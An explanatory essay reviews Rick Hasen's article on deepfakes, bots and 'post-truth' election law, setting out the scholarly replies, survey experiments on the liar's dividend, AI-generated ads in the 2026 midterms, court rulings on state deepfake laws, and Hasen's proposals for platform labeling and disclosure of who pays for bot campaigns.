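# Rick Hasen's "Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices": American Election Law in a "Post-Truth" World

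## What is the article about, and what harm does Hasen expect from deepfakes?

Richard L. Hasen's *Deep Fakes, Bots, and Siloed Justices* is an essay on American election law, which governs voting, campaigning and campaign finance. Hasen, then a professor of law and political science at the University of California, Irvine, gave an earlier version as the Childress Memorial Lecture at St. Louis University School of Law on October 11, 2019. The *Saint Louis University Law Journal* published the essay in May 2020 with replies from two other election-law scholars.

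About a decade earlier, Hasen writes, the big questions in election law included whether the Supreme Court would lift the limits on corporate campaign spending and strike down a key part of the Voting Rights Act. It did both. The questions he now finds most urgent come from new technology and political polarization. On campaign speech, he proposes that large platforms label altered audio and video. On campaign finance, he wants those who pay for online influence to identify themselves, even when they work through bots, which are programs that post or converse online and often pass as people. On voting rights, he worries that judges who follow different news sources will bring different facts to the same case.

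All three rest on Hasen's diagnosis of a "post-truth" era. He means a time when the public disagrees about basic facts and no arbiter is trusted widely enough to settle the dispute, not that objective truth has ceased to exist. His evidence comes mostly from surveys. In a 2019 poll, 83 percent of Democrats said that the Russian government had tried to influence the 2016 election, while 54 percent of Republicans said that it had not. In 2018, about three-quarters of Democrats but only 26 percent of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that human activity is the main cause of global warming. That gap did not close among people who knew more science. Among Democrats, 93 percent of those with high scientific knowledge blamed human activity, compared with 49 percent of those with low knowledge, while among Republicans knowledge made no difference.

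Hasen names two causes, without claiming to explain them fully. The parties have each become more uniform and have moved further apart. The news organizations that once helped people sort truth from fiction have also lost their business model, and with it much of their staff. Roughly 3,000 American journalists lost their jobs or received buyout offers in the first five months of 2019.

The second cause comes from an argument about "cheap speech", communication that costs almost nothing to publish. Hasen (2022), in *What If Nothing Is Enough to Save Us*, credits the term to a 1995 article by Eugene Volokh, a law professor. Volokh was optimistic and predicted that the new media order would be "much more democratic and diverse" than the old one, as quoted in Lawfare's book review *Confronting Misinformation in the Age of Cheap Speech*. Hasen answered him in a 2018 article, *Cheap Speech and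 What It Has Done (to American Democracy)*. He agreed that convenience and variety had increased, but argued that the same collapse in costs had weakened newspapers and political parties and made it easier for propaganda and demagogues to spread.

### The constitutional limits

Any legal remedy has to comply with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The amendment doesn't restrict private companies, so Facebook may delete a video that Congress could not ban.

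Courts apply different levels of scrutiny to laws that regulate speech. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test, the government must show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than that interest requires. Laws that single out speech for its content usually face this test, and many fail it. Intermediate scrutiny requires only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law. For campaign finance disclosure, the Supreme Court uses exacting scrutiny, which requires a substantial relation between the disclosure and a sufficiently important government interest. This test is milder in practice than strict scrutiny, and the Court has upheld most disclosure laws under it because they let voters see who is paying without stopping anyone from speaking.

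The First Amendment also restricts the government's power to compel speech. In 2018 the Court struck down California laws that required certain "crisis pregnancy centers" to notify clients about publicly funded services, including abortion. Requiring someone to label a video or name a donor also compels speech, so this doctrine is relevant to both of Hasen's main remedies.

Hasen thinks the government has a compelling interest in voters' access to truthful political information. The strength of that interest depends on how serious the harm from deepfakes is.

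### From a real tape to the liar's dividend

Hasen's main example is a genuine recording. On October 7, 2016, a month before the presidential election, the *Washington Post* revealed a 2005 video in which Donald Trump, talking near a live microphone with a host of the television program "Access Hollywood", bragged in vulgar terms about kissing and groping women. People across the political spectrum condemned him, and some predicted that his campaign would collapse. Trump apologized. Within an hour of the video's release, WikiLeaks began releasing emails that Russian agents had stolen from the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign. Hasen suggests this may be one reason Trump's campaign survived.

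About a year later, according to the *New York Times*, Trump told a senator and an adviser that the tape was not authentic. He also told the senator he was looking for someone to check whether the voice was his. He apparently never said in public that the tape was inauthentic. People had seen and heard it, and Hasen finds it hard to know whether anyone believed Trump's claim.

Hasen expects future candidates in that position to fare better. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Hasen predicted that within a few years a forger could make any politician appear to say the words on the tape, and that the result could spread virally. Voters might believe the forgery, but he gives more attention to the danger that they will stop believing genuine recordings. Here he follows the political scientist Brendan Nyhan,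 who wrote in February 2019 about ordinary online misinformation. Nyhan argued that the main risk was less that people would believe falsehoods than that they would discount everything, because anything might be false. Hasen expects deepfakes to strengthen this effect, especially among young people, who already trust the news media less than older people do.

Hasen explains how general doubt does damage using the economist George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, the "market for lemons". For example, suppose half the used cars for sale are good and worth $10,000 to a buyer, and half are lemons worth $4,000. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't, so buyers offer the average, $7,000. Owners of good cars want at least $8,000, so they keep them. Buyers realize that only lemons remain, and the price drops to $4,000. The good cars go unsold, even though many buyers would have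 paid $9,000 for one and many owners would have accepted that price.

The same arithmetic applies to news. A reader might be willing to pay $10 a month for an honest source and nothing for a dishonest one, but be unable to tell them apart. A subscription is then worth $9 to her if one source in ten is dishonest, and $5 if half are. A newsroom that spends $7 per reader on reporting covers its costs in the first case and closes in the second. In this example, it can no longer cover its costs once more than 30 percent of sources are dishonest, and each honest newsroom that closes raises the share of dishonest sources among those that remain.

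The model depends on buyers' ignorance, a problem that Hasen notes dealers such as CarMax and cheap online information have partly solved for used cars. He had seen no comparable solution for misinformation. He thinks the cheap speech era has weakened the newspaper reputations that might have helped, and a clip in a social media feed often has no such reputation behind it. His labeling law would inform viewers about a clip much as a vehicle history report informs buyers about a car.

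Such a market hurts honest sources, but it also benefits the guilty, an effect that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend." Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a politician can more plausibly dismiss a true recording as fake, even if no deepfake of that politician exists. Trump's private remarks about the tape were an early attempt to do this, at a time when the technology did little to make such a denial plausible.

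### Objections to the diagnosis

*Truth, Democracy, and the Limits of Law* (Tokaji 2020), the milder of the two published replies, mainly urges scholars to stop using the phrase "post-truth world". Tokaji argues that the world is no more post-truth after 2016 than it was post-racial after Barack Obama's election in 2008. Using the phrase appears to concede that people can no longer agree on facts, which helps those who benefit from cynicism. Tokaji accepts most of Hasen's diagnosis and remedies. If anything, he thinks things are worse, because many public figures do not care whether what they say is true, which he considers more corrosive than lying. But he does not blame technology for this, since polarization had been rising for decades. Hasen's definition already rejects the meaning Tokaji fears, so their disagreement is about the phrase's effect outside legal scholarship.

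Charles (2020), in *Motivated Reasoning, Post-Truth, and Election Law*, finds Hasen's definition too broad to be useful. He points out that Americans agree on countless facts, including who won the 2019 basketball championship. The disagreements that Hasen lists all follow party lines, a pattern political scientists already call partisan motivated reasoning, the habit of judging evidence by whether it suits one's own side. Hasen's climate figures fit this account well. A shortage of reliable information would not explain why better-informed Republicans failed to move toward the scientific view.

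Hasen acknowledges motivated reasoning, citing an experiment by the economist Michael Thaler in which people put too much trust in news that favored their party. He and Charles disagree about how much of the problem it explains. The "Access Hollywood" episode gives Charles some support. Trump had apologized for the tape and was not disputing it when he won, so his voters did not need to doubt the recording to stay with him.

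Charles adds that campaign lies are old and that courts have long dealt with them. In the 1970s, New York's election board adopted a Fair Campaign Code that prohibited misrepresenting a candidate's qualifications or positions. Joseph Ferris, a candidate for the state Assembly, sued after facing a complaint that he had misstated his opponent's voting record. A federal court struck down the rules, though it acknowledged that calculated falsehoods can breed cynicism and apathy. Charles thinks deepfakes raise the same question with newer tools. He also objects that Hasen groups together foreign interference, candidates' lies and distrust of voting machines, which probably have different causes and need different remedies.

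Charles's last objection is that there was little evidence of harm. He quotes the same Nyhan essay that Hasen relies on. Nyhan reported that relatively few people read fake news in 2016, that fewer did so before the 2018 election, and that no credible evidence showed it had changed the 2016 outcome. Both uses of the essay can be right, because hearing that fabricated stories are everywhere may be enough to create general distrust, even if few people read them. The figures cover fake news websites rather than deepfakes, which Charles allowed might turn out differently.

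In 2022, at an online symposium on Hasen's book *Cheap Speech*, Charles discussed Akerlof's lemons model, in which buyers want good cars but cannot identify them. In a passage that Hasen quotes, Charles wrote that another, perhaps larger, group of voters is "not in the market for truthful political information". If these voters want stories that flatter their party, sellers who provide such stories are not cheating them, and better labels will not change what they choose.

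Hasen replied that if Charles is right, the problem is much harder, and efforts should focus less on people who crave misinformation and more on those in the middle who can still be persuaded. He hoped for a coalition of the left and the center-right around ideals such as the rule of law, but admitted that polarization makes one harder to build. This is a real retreat from the picture of a whole electorate unable to find the truth. The lemons model would then apply to only one part of the public, and the value of Hasen's remedies would depend on how large that part is, though even a fairly small group could matter in a close election.

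### Experiments on the liar's dividend

Hasen predicted a liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested that prediction in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant saw a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it.

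Two of the experiments, with identical designs, compared text with video. Participants either watched a clip of the politician or read a transcript. The politician then gave no response, or falsely dismissed the story as fake in one of two ways. In what the researchers call informational uncertainty, the politician stressed how hard it has become to know what is true. In oppositional rallying, the politician blamed political opponents. Participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician. The table gives the change in support compared with no response, in standard deviations. By the usual conventions of political psychology, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

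| False claim | Text, Feb. 2021 | Text, Nov. 2022 | Video, Feb. 2021 | Video, Nov. 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informational uncertainty | 0.19 | 0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Oppositional rallying | 0.15 | 0.21 | no clear effect | 0.14 |

The liar's dividend is real for written reports. In the 2021 experiment, 44 percent of those who read the transcript and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also saw either false claim. The false claims had far less effect on people who watched video. This matches Hasen's remark that people knew what they had seen on the tape, but gives little support to his forecast that later candidates would escape such evidence.

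The excuse worked against video only once, in the later experiment. In the 21 months between the experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 percent, so growing awareness may have made the excuse more believable, as Hasen would expect. But the second experiment also took place just after the 2022 midterms, when partisan feeling was strong, and it recruited participants through a different company. Schiff and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Video generators have also improved much since 2022, and viewers who know this may no longer trust a clip as much.

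The false claims also raised support across partisan groups, which suggests that party loyalty doesn't explain everything. They did not consistently lower belief in the scandal, so voters may reward a denial for reasons other than doubt. Nor did they generally reduce trust in the media. That counts against the idea that each false claim spreads distrust to all news, though a single exposure in a survey is a weak test of an effect that would build up over years.

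A further text-only experiment compared calling the story fake with other responses. Calling it fake earned more support than apologizing and did at least as well as a plain denial. The comparison with denial is relevant to Charles's point that campaign lies are old. If a plain denial works about as well, much of the dividend may come from denial itself, which politicians could use long before deepfakes.

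### Deepfakes in the 2026 midterms

When Charles wrote that deepfakes had not yet had an impact, there were few in American campaigns to study. By 2026 that had changed. According to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, spending to promote these ads was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind 90 percent of the ads. The multiple is so large partly because spending in the 2024 cycle was only around $60,000.

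According to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material during the election cycle, most of which did not disclose it to voters. Walker (2026) writes in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* that the great majority came from Republican campaigns and placed Democratic opponents in fictional scenes. In *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*, Solender (2026) mentions props including defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card.

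Hasen had pictured a forged clip spreading virally on social media, but the fakes in the midterms were largely paid advertising from campaigns and their allies. His forecast that fakes would become easy to make has held up. We cannot tell from the sums and counts whether the ads changed votes, or whether they caused the harm Hasen stressed, which is that voters come to doubt genuine recordings.

They do bear on the lemons model's assumption that buyers cannot inspect the goods. A voter in 2026 might have tried asking a chatbot whether a clip was real. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August and ran follow-up tests in October. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify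 AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves.

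## Would a law that makes platforms label deepfakes be constitutional, and would it work?

Hasen would require large platforms to label deepfakes, which voters cannot easily identify for themselves. He expects the Supreme Court to reject most laws that punish false campaign speech, but he thinks his labeling law would probably survive. He considers the government's interest in informed voters easy to establish, but someone in government would have to decide what is false. Hasen points to President Trump, who routinely called ordinary reporting "fake news". An agency under such a leader could declare true statements false, which Hasen says would be worse than the problem the law was meant to solve.

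### Why Hasen doubts laws against campaign lies

The Court once seemed more open to such laws. In *Brown v. Hartlage* (1982), it said in passing that the First Amendment does not protect demonstrable falsehoods in the same way as true statements. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), it struck down the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about receiving military honors.

No opinion in *Alvarez* won a majority. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, refused to treat false statements as a category of speech outside the First Amendment, as the Court has done with obscenity. He thought the normal remedy for a lie was "counterspeech", meaning a truthful reply. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, also voted to strike down the Act, but he applied intermediate scrutiny. He accepted that political lies are more likely than others to change what people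 do, since they may win votes, but he considered prosecution especially dangerous in politics because prosecuting a candidate may also change the result. Justice Samuel Alito dissented and would have upheld the Act, though even he wrote that on matters such as history and the social sciences "it is perilous to permit the state to be the arbiter of truth."

Hasen reads the three opinions in *Alvarez* as showing that all the justices were skeptical of laws against campaign lies. This is a prediction, since the case was not about an election, but all three opinions support it.

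### What he thinks the government may do

Hasen thinks the government could constitutionally ban false election speech, his term for false statements about when, where or how to vote. He relies on a footnote in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), a case about political clothing at polling places, in which the Court did not doubt that a state may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." If the election is on Tuesday, a post saying that Democrats vote on Wednesday is plainly false, and an official can see that without making a political judgment. Hasen would also let the government order large platforms to remove such posts.

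Hasen is more cautious about laws against statements that mislead without being false. A flyer in University of Wisconsin dormitories once told students to vote "at the polling place of your choice". A ballot cast in the wrong place would not count, but he doubts that anyone could write a law against such flyers without risking political censorship.

The government may also publish its own view of what is true, because the First Amendment does not require it to be neutral when it speaks for itself. Voters could then decide whether to trust the agency. Charles replies that party loyalty will affect that decision too. He adds that neither a ban on false election speech nor official fact-checking addresses Hasen's initial concern, forged recordings of candidates. Hasen proposes the labeling law to address those forgeries.

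### How the labeling law would work

The law would apply to social media platforms and other websites with many users. They would have to use "the best reasonably available technology" to find altered audio and video and mark it "altered". Regulators, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, would define that standard, considering cost and effectiveness. They would also define alteration to exclude ordinary cropping and color correction. The law would not require platforms to remove anything, but they could still delete, demote or promote a clip.

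Suppose a forger makes a video of a candidate confessing to bribery. The platform would have to mark it "altered" but could leave it up. A comedian's fake confession would get the same mark, even if the comedian had already labeled it as parody. Hasen allows no exception for satire, so platforms would not have to decide what counts as satire, and he thinks the mark would not interfere with the joke. A genuine confession tape would carry no mark, which should give viewers more reason to believe it. Hasen hopes this will repair the market for lemons. The law would not cover a written post falsely accusing the candidate of bribery. He relies on public pressure on the platforms to counter written lies, and perhaps on antitrust law if that fails.

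Hasen considers altered recordings the easier problem because a platform can compare the clip with the original. In 2018 the White House press secretary shared a video in which the CNN reporter Jim Acosta appeared to chop at an intern's arm. In the original, his arm moved only as the two struggled over a microphone. A clip that AI generates from scratch has no original, so the platform has to infer from the file itself whether the clip is synthetic, which is less certain than a comparison.

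### The constitutional argument

Hasen begins his answer to the compelled-speech cases by arguing that the label is neutral. Platforms would apply it to a deepfake regardless of which party it helps or whether its maker meant to amuse or deceive.

His main precedent is *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Ohio required lawyers' ads for contingency fees, which clients pay only if they win, to disclose that clients might still owe some costs. The Court upheld this rule under a lenient test that lets the government require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" in commercial advertising unless the requirement is unjustified or unduly burdensome.

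*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) concerned crisis pregnancy center notices on a controversial subject, but the Court reaffirmed that the government may require factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. Hasen thinks an "altered" label qualifies because whether someone altered a video is a verifiable fact, and the label involves no judgment about why they did it. He also argues that platforms remain commercial enterprises even when people use them for politics.

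Charles finds that last step not credible. He considers political deepfakes core political speech, and he cites *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), in which the Court said that commercial speech loses its commercial character when it is "inextricably intertwined" with fully protected speech. He doubts that the government can make a platform judge whether someone else's message is authentic and then publish its conclusion.

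Hasen and Charles disagree partly about whose speech matters. Hasen focuses on a company describing what it distributes, while Charles focuses on a person whose political message carries a warning label. *Zauderer* supports Hasen's argument less than he suggests, because it concerned an advertiser's statements about his own services, whereas a platform would be describing a user's speech.

If *Zauderer* does not apply, courts are much more likely to strike down the labeling law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must use an effective alternative that restricts less speech, if there is one. Hasen names a possible alternative, which is for an agency to publish its own list of altered clips. The Court reasoned similarly in *NIFLA* when it said California could have informed women about its services without using the centers.

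Tokaji supports the labeling law but shares Hasen's concern about *NIFLA*. The Court had previously upheld required disclosures about abortion, campaign spending and referendum petitions. He thinks it may now be less tolerant of such requirements, given how its five more conservative members voted in *NIFLA*. He points out that platforms can label clips voluntarily, as Twitter began to do while Hasen's essay was going to press.

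Hasen also defends his proposal by contrasting it with AB 730, a 2019 California law inspired by a crudely altered video that made House Speaker Nancy Pelosi seem drunk. For 60 days before an election, AB 730 barred people from distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate if they acted with actual malice and meant to damage the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. "Actual malice" means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. The law exempted satire, the news media, and clips labeled "manipulated". Candidates could sue for damages and for an order to stop distribution.

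Hasen thinks this law is more vulnerable than the one he proposes, because the boundaries of satire and deception are unclear and a court order may stop speech before anyone hears it. He also considers "manipulated" more pejorative than "altered". He cites *Cook v. Gralike* (2001), in which the Court rejected a plan to print on ballots that certain candidates had "disregarded" voters' instructions on term limits. But the difference between "manipulated" and "altered" seems small, and many viewers may take either as an accusation.

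### What courts have done with later laws

Most state deepfake laws date from 2024 or later. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 states with election deepfake laws in June 2026, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral* (2026). Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a warning. Hasen's proposed law would apply to platforms, as California's AB 2655 did, whereas most of the laws that have reached the courts apply to the people who make or spread deepfakes.

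| Law | Whom it binds | What it requires | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | Removal or labeling of deceptive election content | Struck down in August 2025 under a federal statute |
| California AB 2839 | People who post or repost | No deceptive election content; disclaimers on satire | Struck down in August 2025 under the First Amendment |
| Hawaii Act 191 | People who distribute political ads | A disclaimer on deceptive content | Struck down in January 2026 under the First Amendment |
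| Montana's AI ad law | Political advertisers | A disclaimer on negative AI-generated ads | Blocked in September 2026 for one political committee and its ad coordinator |
| Minnesota's deepfake ban | People who spread deepfakes | No deepfakes meant to influence an election | In force; no appellate ruling on whether it is constitutional |

AB 2655 came closest to covering the same parties as Hasen's proposal, but the ruling against it left the constitutional question open. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Judge John Mendez relied on Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what their users post. He declined to rule on the free-speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. Hasen defends his labeling law only on constitutional grounds and does not discuss Section 230, so a state that copied his proposal might well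 lose under that statute too. Congress could avoid the problem by passing the law itself, because it can make exceptions to its own statutes.

Mendez did reach the First Amendment in his ruling on AB 2839, a case whose plaintiffs included the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site. Lyons (2025) explains in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0* that Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections but found that the law went too far. It covered content that was only "reasonably likely" to cause harm, and it let any recipient sue. Mendez also wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke," and the disclaimers that the law required on satire were so large that they could fill a phone screen.

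This contradicts Hasen's claim that labels would leave satire unharmed. His version might fare better, because a small mark added by the platform would intrude less than a full-screen notice the comedian has to insert. But satirists whose jokes depend on the audience briefly believing the fake would still have grounds to object.

In Hawaii, Judge Shanlyn Park also accepted that the state had a compelling interest, Calvert (2026) reports in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*. Act 191 required a disclaimer throughout a video, in letters at least as large as any other text. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* quotes Park's reasoning at length. She found that counterspeech, voter education and existing laws such as defamation could serve the state's purpose while restricting less speech. Hawaii's expert had argued that deepfakes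 spread too fast for counterspeech, but the plaintiffs' expert replied that written misinformation spreads quickly too.

Park also found Act 191 too vague, because speakers had to guess whether a clip risked harming a candidate's prospects. Hasen's law largely avoids this problem because it depends only on whether someone altered the clip. Park's reasoning about counterspeech is a greater threat to his law, since a court using strict scrutiny could apply the same reasoning to platform labels.

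Montana's law had a narrower flaw. It required disclaimers on negative ads with AI-generated content, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Manney's opinion piece *Montana Wanted to Stop AI Lies* (2026) gives viewpoint discrimination as the judge's concern. Hasen's label would apply equally to a fake that flattered a candidate. The judge's order protects only a former legislator and the political committee whose ads he coordinates, according to Lutey's *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026).

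Several of these disputes are unresolved. California has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, and the appeal appears to be undecided. Two free-speech groups filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) in that case in March. In August 2026 the Babylon Bee asked a federal court to block New Mexico's disclaimer law as well.

Minnesota's deepfake ban has survived so far for procedural reasons. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, refused to block it. One challenger, a state legislator, had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The other, a political commentator, lacked standing because he had not shown an injury that would entitle him to sue, according to Moreno (2026), in *8th Circ.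 Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*. An early attempt by X, formerly Twitter, also failed for lack of standing in December 2025, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*.

### A setback for bans on false election speech

The Eighth Circuit has been less favorable to the measure that Hasen considered safest. A separate Minnesota law prohibits people from knowingly making false statements within 60 days of an election with the intent to keep someone from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance, which brought the *Mansky* case, wanted to keep saying that felons under supervision after prison cannot vote. A state statute lets them vote, but the group argues that the state constitution does not.

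In August 2026 the court ordered a preliminary injunction protecting the group. Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, wrote for the court that the *Mansky* footnote allows such bans only when they otherwise comply with the First Amendment. He found no historical category of unprotected speech that covers false statements about voting, so he applied strict scrutiny. The law failed partly because Minnesota had contact details for every felon under supervision and could have told them their rights. It also covered false claims that discourage eligible voters but not those that encourage ineligible ones, such as an ad telling 16-year-olds they can vote.

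Hasen's example, a ban on false statements about the election date, is easier to defend because nobody can reasonably dispute the date, whereas the Alliance was arguing about what the law means. Hasen had suggested that a ban on false election speech might escape strict scrutiny, but the Eighth Circuit rejected that position. A law limited to dates and polling places might survive in that circuit, but only if it passed strict scrutiny.

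### A platform law closer to Hasen's design

California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by AB 853 in 2025, is closer to Hasen's proposal than the laws courts have struck down. Like his proposal, it binds platforms, applies regardless of a clip's viewpoint and does not require removal. From January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data, information attached to a file about how it was made or changed. They must tell users when that data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content.

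The main difference is that the law requires platforms to read data already in the file, but not to detect unmarked fakes. A forger can remove the data or use a program that never adds it, so the law will work best on people who are not trying to hide anything. Hasen's requirement would reach more forgeries, but only if platforms can detect them.

### Would labels help?

Laws that make speakers label their own fakes depend on the speakers' cooperation, and someone who makes a fake to deceive has little reason to label it. By early September 2026, about seven in ten of the ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's count carried no AI disclosure, the Kansas Press Association reports. Some of these ads were not deceptive, and the count does not show how many broke a law. Still, the missing disclosures are a practical reason to put the duty on platforms, as Hasen proposes.

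Labels do seem to affect belief. The same article describes two experiments, published in 2025, in which 7,579 Americans saw misleading AI-generated images, and those who saw warning labels were less likely to believe the posts' claims. Labels that only identified an image as AI-generated, the closest to Hasen's "altered" label, did little to change people's willingness to share or otherwise engage with it. The experiments tested still images and did not measure votes, so they give only indirect evidence about how labeling a video of a candidate would affect voters.

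Labels can also make people doubt things that are true. In another study the article describes, people rated headlines as less accurate when the headlines carried an AI label. This is a problem for Hasen's claim that his label is purely factual. "Altered" describes how someone made a clip, but viewers may take it to mean that the clip's message is false. If an ad used an altered image to make an accurate point about a candidate's record, the label might lead viewers to reject the point.

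All this assumes that platforms label the right clips. Hasen acknowledged in 2020 that detection technology could not yet catch the most sophisticated deepfakes, though he expected investment to improve it. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, most chatbots could not identify AI-generated media. That is discouraging for voters who use chatbots to check clips themselves, but it is weaker evidence about the specialized detectors that a platform would use.

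Even a good detector could produce many wrong labels, because most clips are genuine. Suppose a platform carries a million political clips, of which 10,000 are altered, and its detector catches 90 percent of the altered clips and wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine ones. It would label 9,000 altered clips and 19,800 genuine ones, so more than two-thirds of the labels would be wrong. The unlabeled clips would be more trustworthy than the full set, since about one in a thousand would be altered rather than one in a hundred. But they would include the 1,000 altered clips the detector missed, which viewers might trust more because they had no label.

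The platform could label only the clips it was nearly certain about, but then more fakes would go unlabeled. The worst error would be to mark a genuine recording of a politician's misconduct as "altered". The politician could then cite the label as evidence that the recording was fake, and the law would increase the liar's dividend.

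## How would Hasen reveal who is behind bots and online campaigns?

Hasen would use campaign finance law to show voters who paid to spread an altered clip, since a label on the clip would not. His main example is Alabama's December 2017 special election for the U.S. Senate, between Republican Roy Moore and Democrat Doug Jones.

During the race, a Facebook page called "Dry Alabama" showed car wrecks and families ruined by drink, and demanded a statewide ban on alcohol. It appeared to come from Baptists who supported Moore, and a companion Twitter feed urged people to "Pray for Roy Moore." Progressive Democrats actually ran both, expecting the talk of prohibition to put off moderate, business-minded Republicans. Charles recounts that Moore's opponents also created thousands of fake Russian accounts that followed him on Twitter, so that he appeared to have Russian support.

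Jones apparently knew nothing about this. He won by less than two percentage points, and nobody has shown that the deception decided the race. Voters learned who was responsible only after the election, through leaks to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*.

Some of the material was false and some was accurate or opinion, but Hasen objects mainly to its hidden source. He argues that busy voters use a speaker's identity as a shortcut. In 2010 the utility PG&E supplied almost all of the $46 million behind a California ballot measure that would have benefited it. State law put the company's name on every ad for the measure, which narrowly lost even though its opponents spent very little. One defeat can't prove the name made the difference, but it is consistent with his argument.

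### The gap in federal law

Candidates, parties and campaign committees must report what they spend on elections. Other spenders must report express advocacy, which means messages that directly urge a vote for or against a candidate. They must also report some television and radio ads that mention a candidate within 30 days before a primary or 60 days before a general election, according to Tokaji.

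In 2016 Russian operatives paid for online advertising that said "Hillary Clinton is a Satan!" The disclosure rules did not cover it because it did not expressly tell anyone how to vote and did not run on television or radio. "Pray for Roy Moore" is not express advocacy either, so the people behind "Dry Alabama" could probably keep their names secret unless they registered as a political committee. Hasen had argued for closing this gap since 2005, but opponents of any regulation of politics on the internet had blocked most attempts.

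### What Hasen would require

Hasen would first apply the television and radio rules to online ads, as the Honest Ads Act, a bill before the Senate when he wrote, would have done. But a bot that starts a private conversation with a voter is not running an ad in the ordinary sense, so he also proposes a broader law.

Hasen would require disclosure from anyone who spends more than a set amount using social media to influence votes, directly or indirectly, for or against a candidate or ballot measure. They would have to report to the government how much they spent and where the money ultimately came from, and certify to the platform, under penalty of perjury, that they had filed the report. Where the technology allows, the message would include a link identifying the sender. Hasen wants the spending threshold low enough to cover campaigns like Russia's, which spent roughly $100,000 on Facebook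 ads aimed at the 2016 election.

The total would include payments to engineers and consultants as well as to platforms. Suppose the "Dry Alabama" group had paid Facebook $20,000 for ads and $80,000 to the people who designed and ran the campaign, and Congress had set the threshold at $50,000. A law that counted only ad purchases would not require the group to report, but Hasen's rule would, because the group's spending would total $100,000.

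The next question would be whether the group was trying to influence votes. Its posts seemed to favor Moore but aimed to hurt him, which the words "directly or indirectly" are broad enough to cover. The report would then have to name the original donors as well as any company that passed the money along. This matters because, according to Hasen, the billionaire Reid Hoffman funded "Project Alabama", an operation against Moore, through American Engagement Technologies. Hoffman later apologized and said he had not known how the money would be used.

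Before using Facebook and Twitter for the campaign, the group would also have to certify to them that it had made its filing. A suspicious voter could then click a link on the page and learn that the donors were Democrats, not the Baptists she expected. The law would not remove the page or correct anything on it.

Hasen would exempt media companies engaged in journalism and people who can credibly show that disclosure would expose them to harassment. The Federal Election Commission, which enforces federal campaign finance law, has long given the Socialist Workers Party a partial exemption because of the risk of harassment. The law would also not cover an individual who posts an opinion without paying to promote or target it. "Dry Alabama" probably would not qualify for any of these exemptions unless its donors could document a real threat.

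People who hide their identity online, for example by posing as Baptists, may also lie on a form or not file one. Hasen concedes that a platform might have to detect suspicious activity itself, such as Russian operatives organizing rallies for and against Muslims on opposite street corners. He expects the certification rule to give platforms a legal reason to look for such activity. Facebook's voluntary checks had not worked well. Vice News reporters applied to run ads in the names of all 100 senators, and Facebook approved every one.

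### How California's bot law differs

California passed a narrower law in 2018. It prohibits using a bot to mislead someone about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about a message's content and influence a vote or a sale. Anyone who discloses that the account is a bot avoids liability. *Counterfeit Campaign Speech*, a 2018 *Harvard Law Review* essay, argues that the law may survive a First Amendment challenge because the law still allows bots to speak. The essay also reports critics' worries that the law is vague and that enforcing it could unmask anonymous speakers.

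The law would have done little in Alabama. It would not have covered the "Dry Alabama" posts, because people wrote them. The operators of the sham Russian accounts might have had to disclose that the accounts were bots, if following a candidate counts as communicating with someone, but they could have stayed anonymous. Hasen's rule would instead make operators name their donors, whether they used software or typed every message by hand.

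### The constitutional defense

In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that campaign disclosure can inform voters, deter corruption and help officials enforce other rules, such as the ban on foreign spending. Hasen's proposal goes further than most disclosure laws the Court has upheld under exacting scrutiny, because it covers messages that never mention voting.

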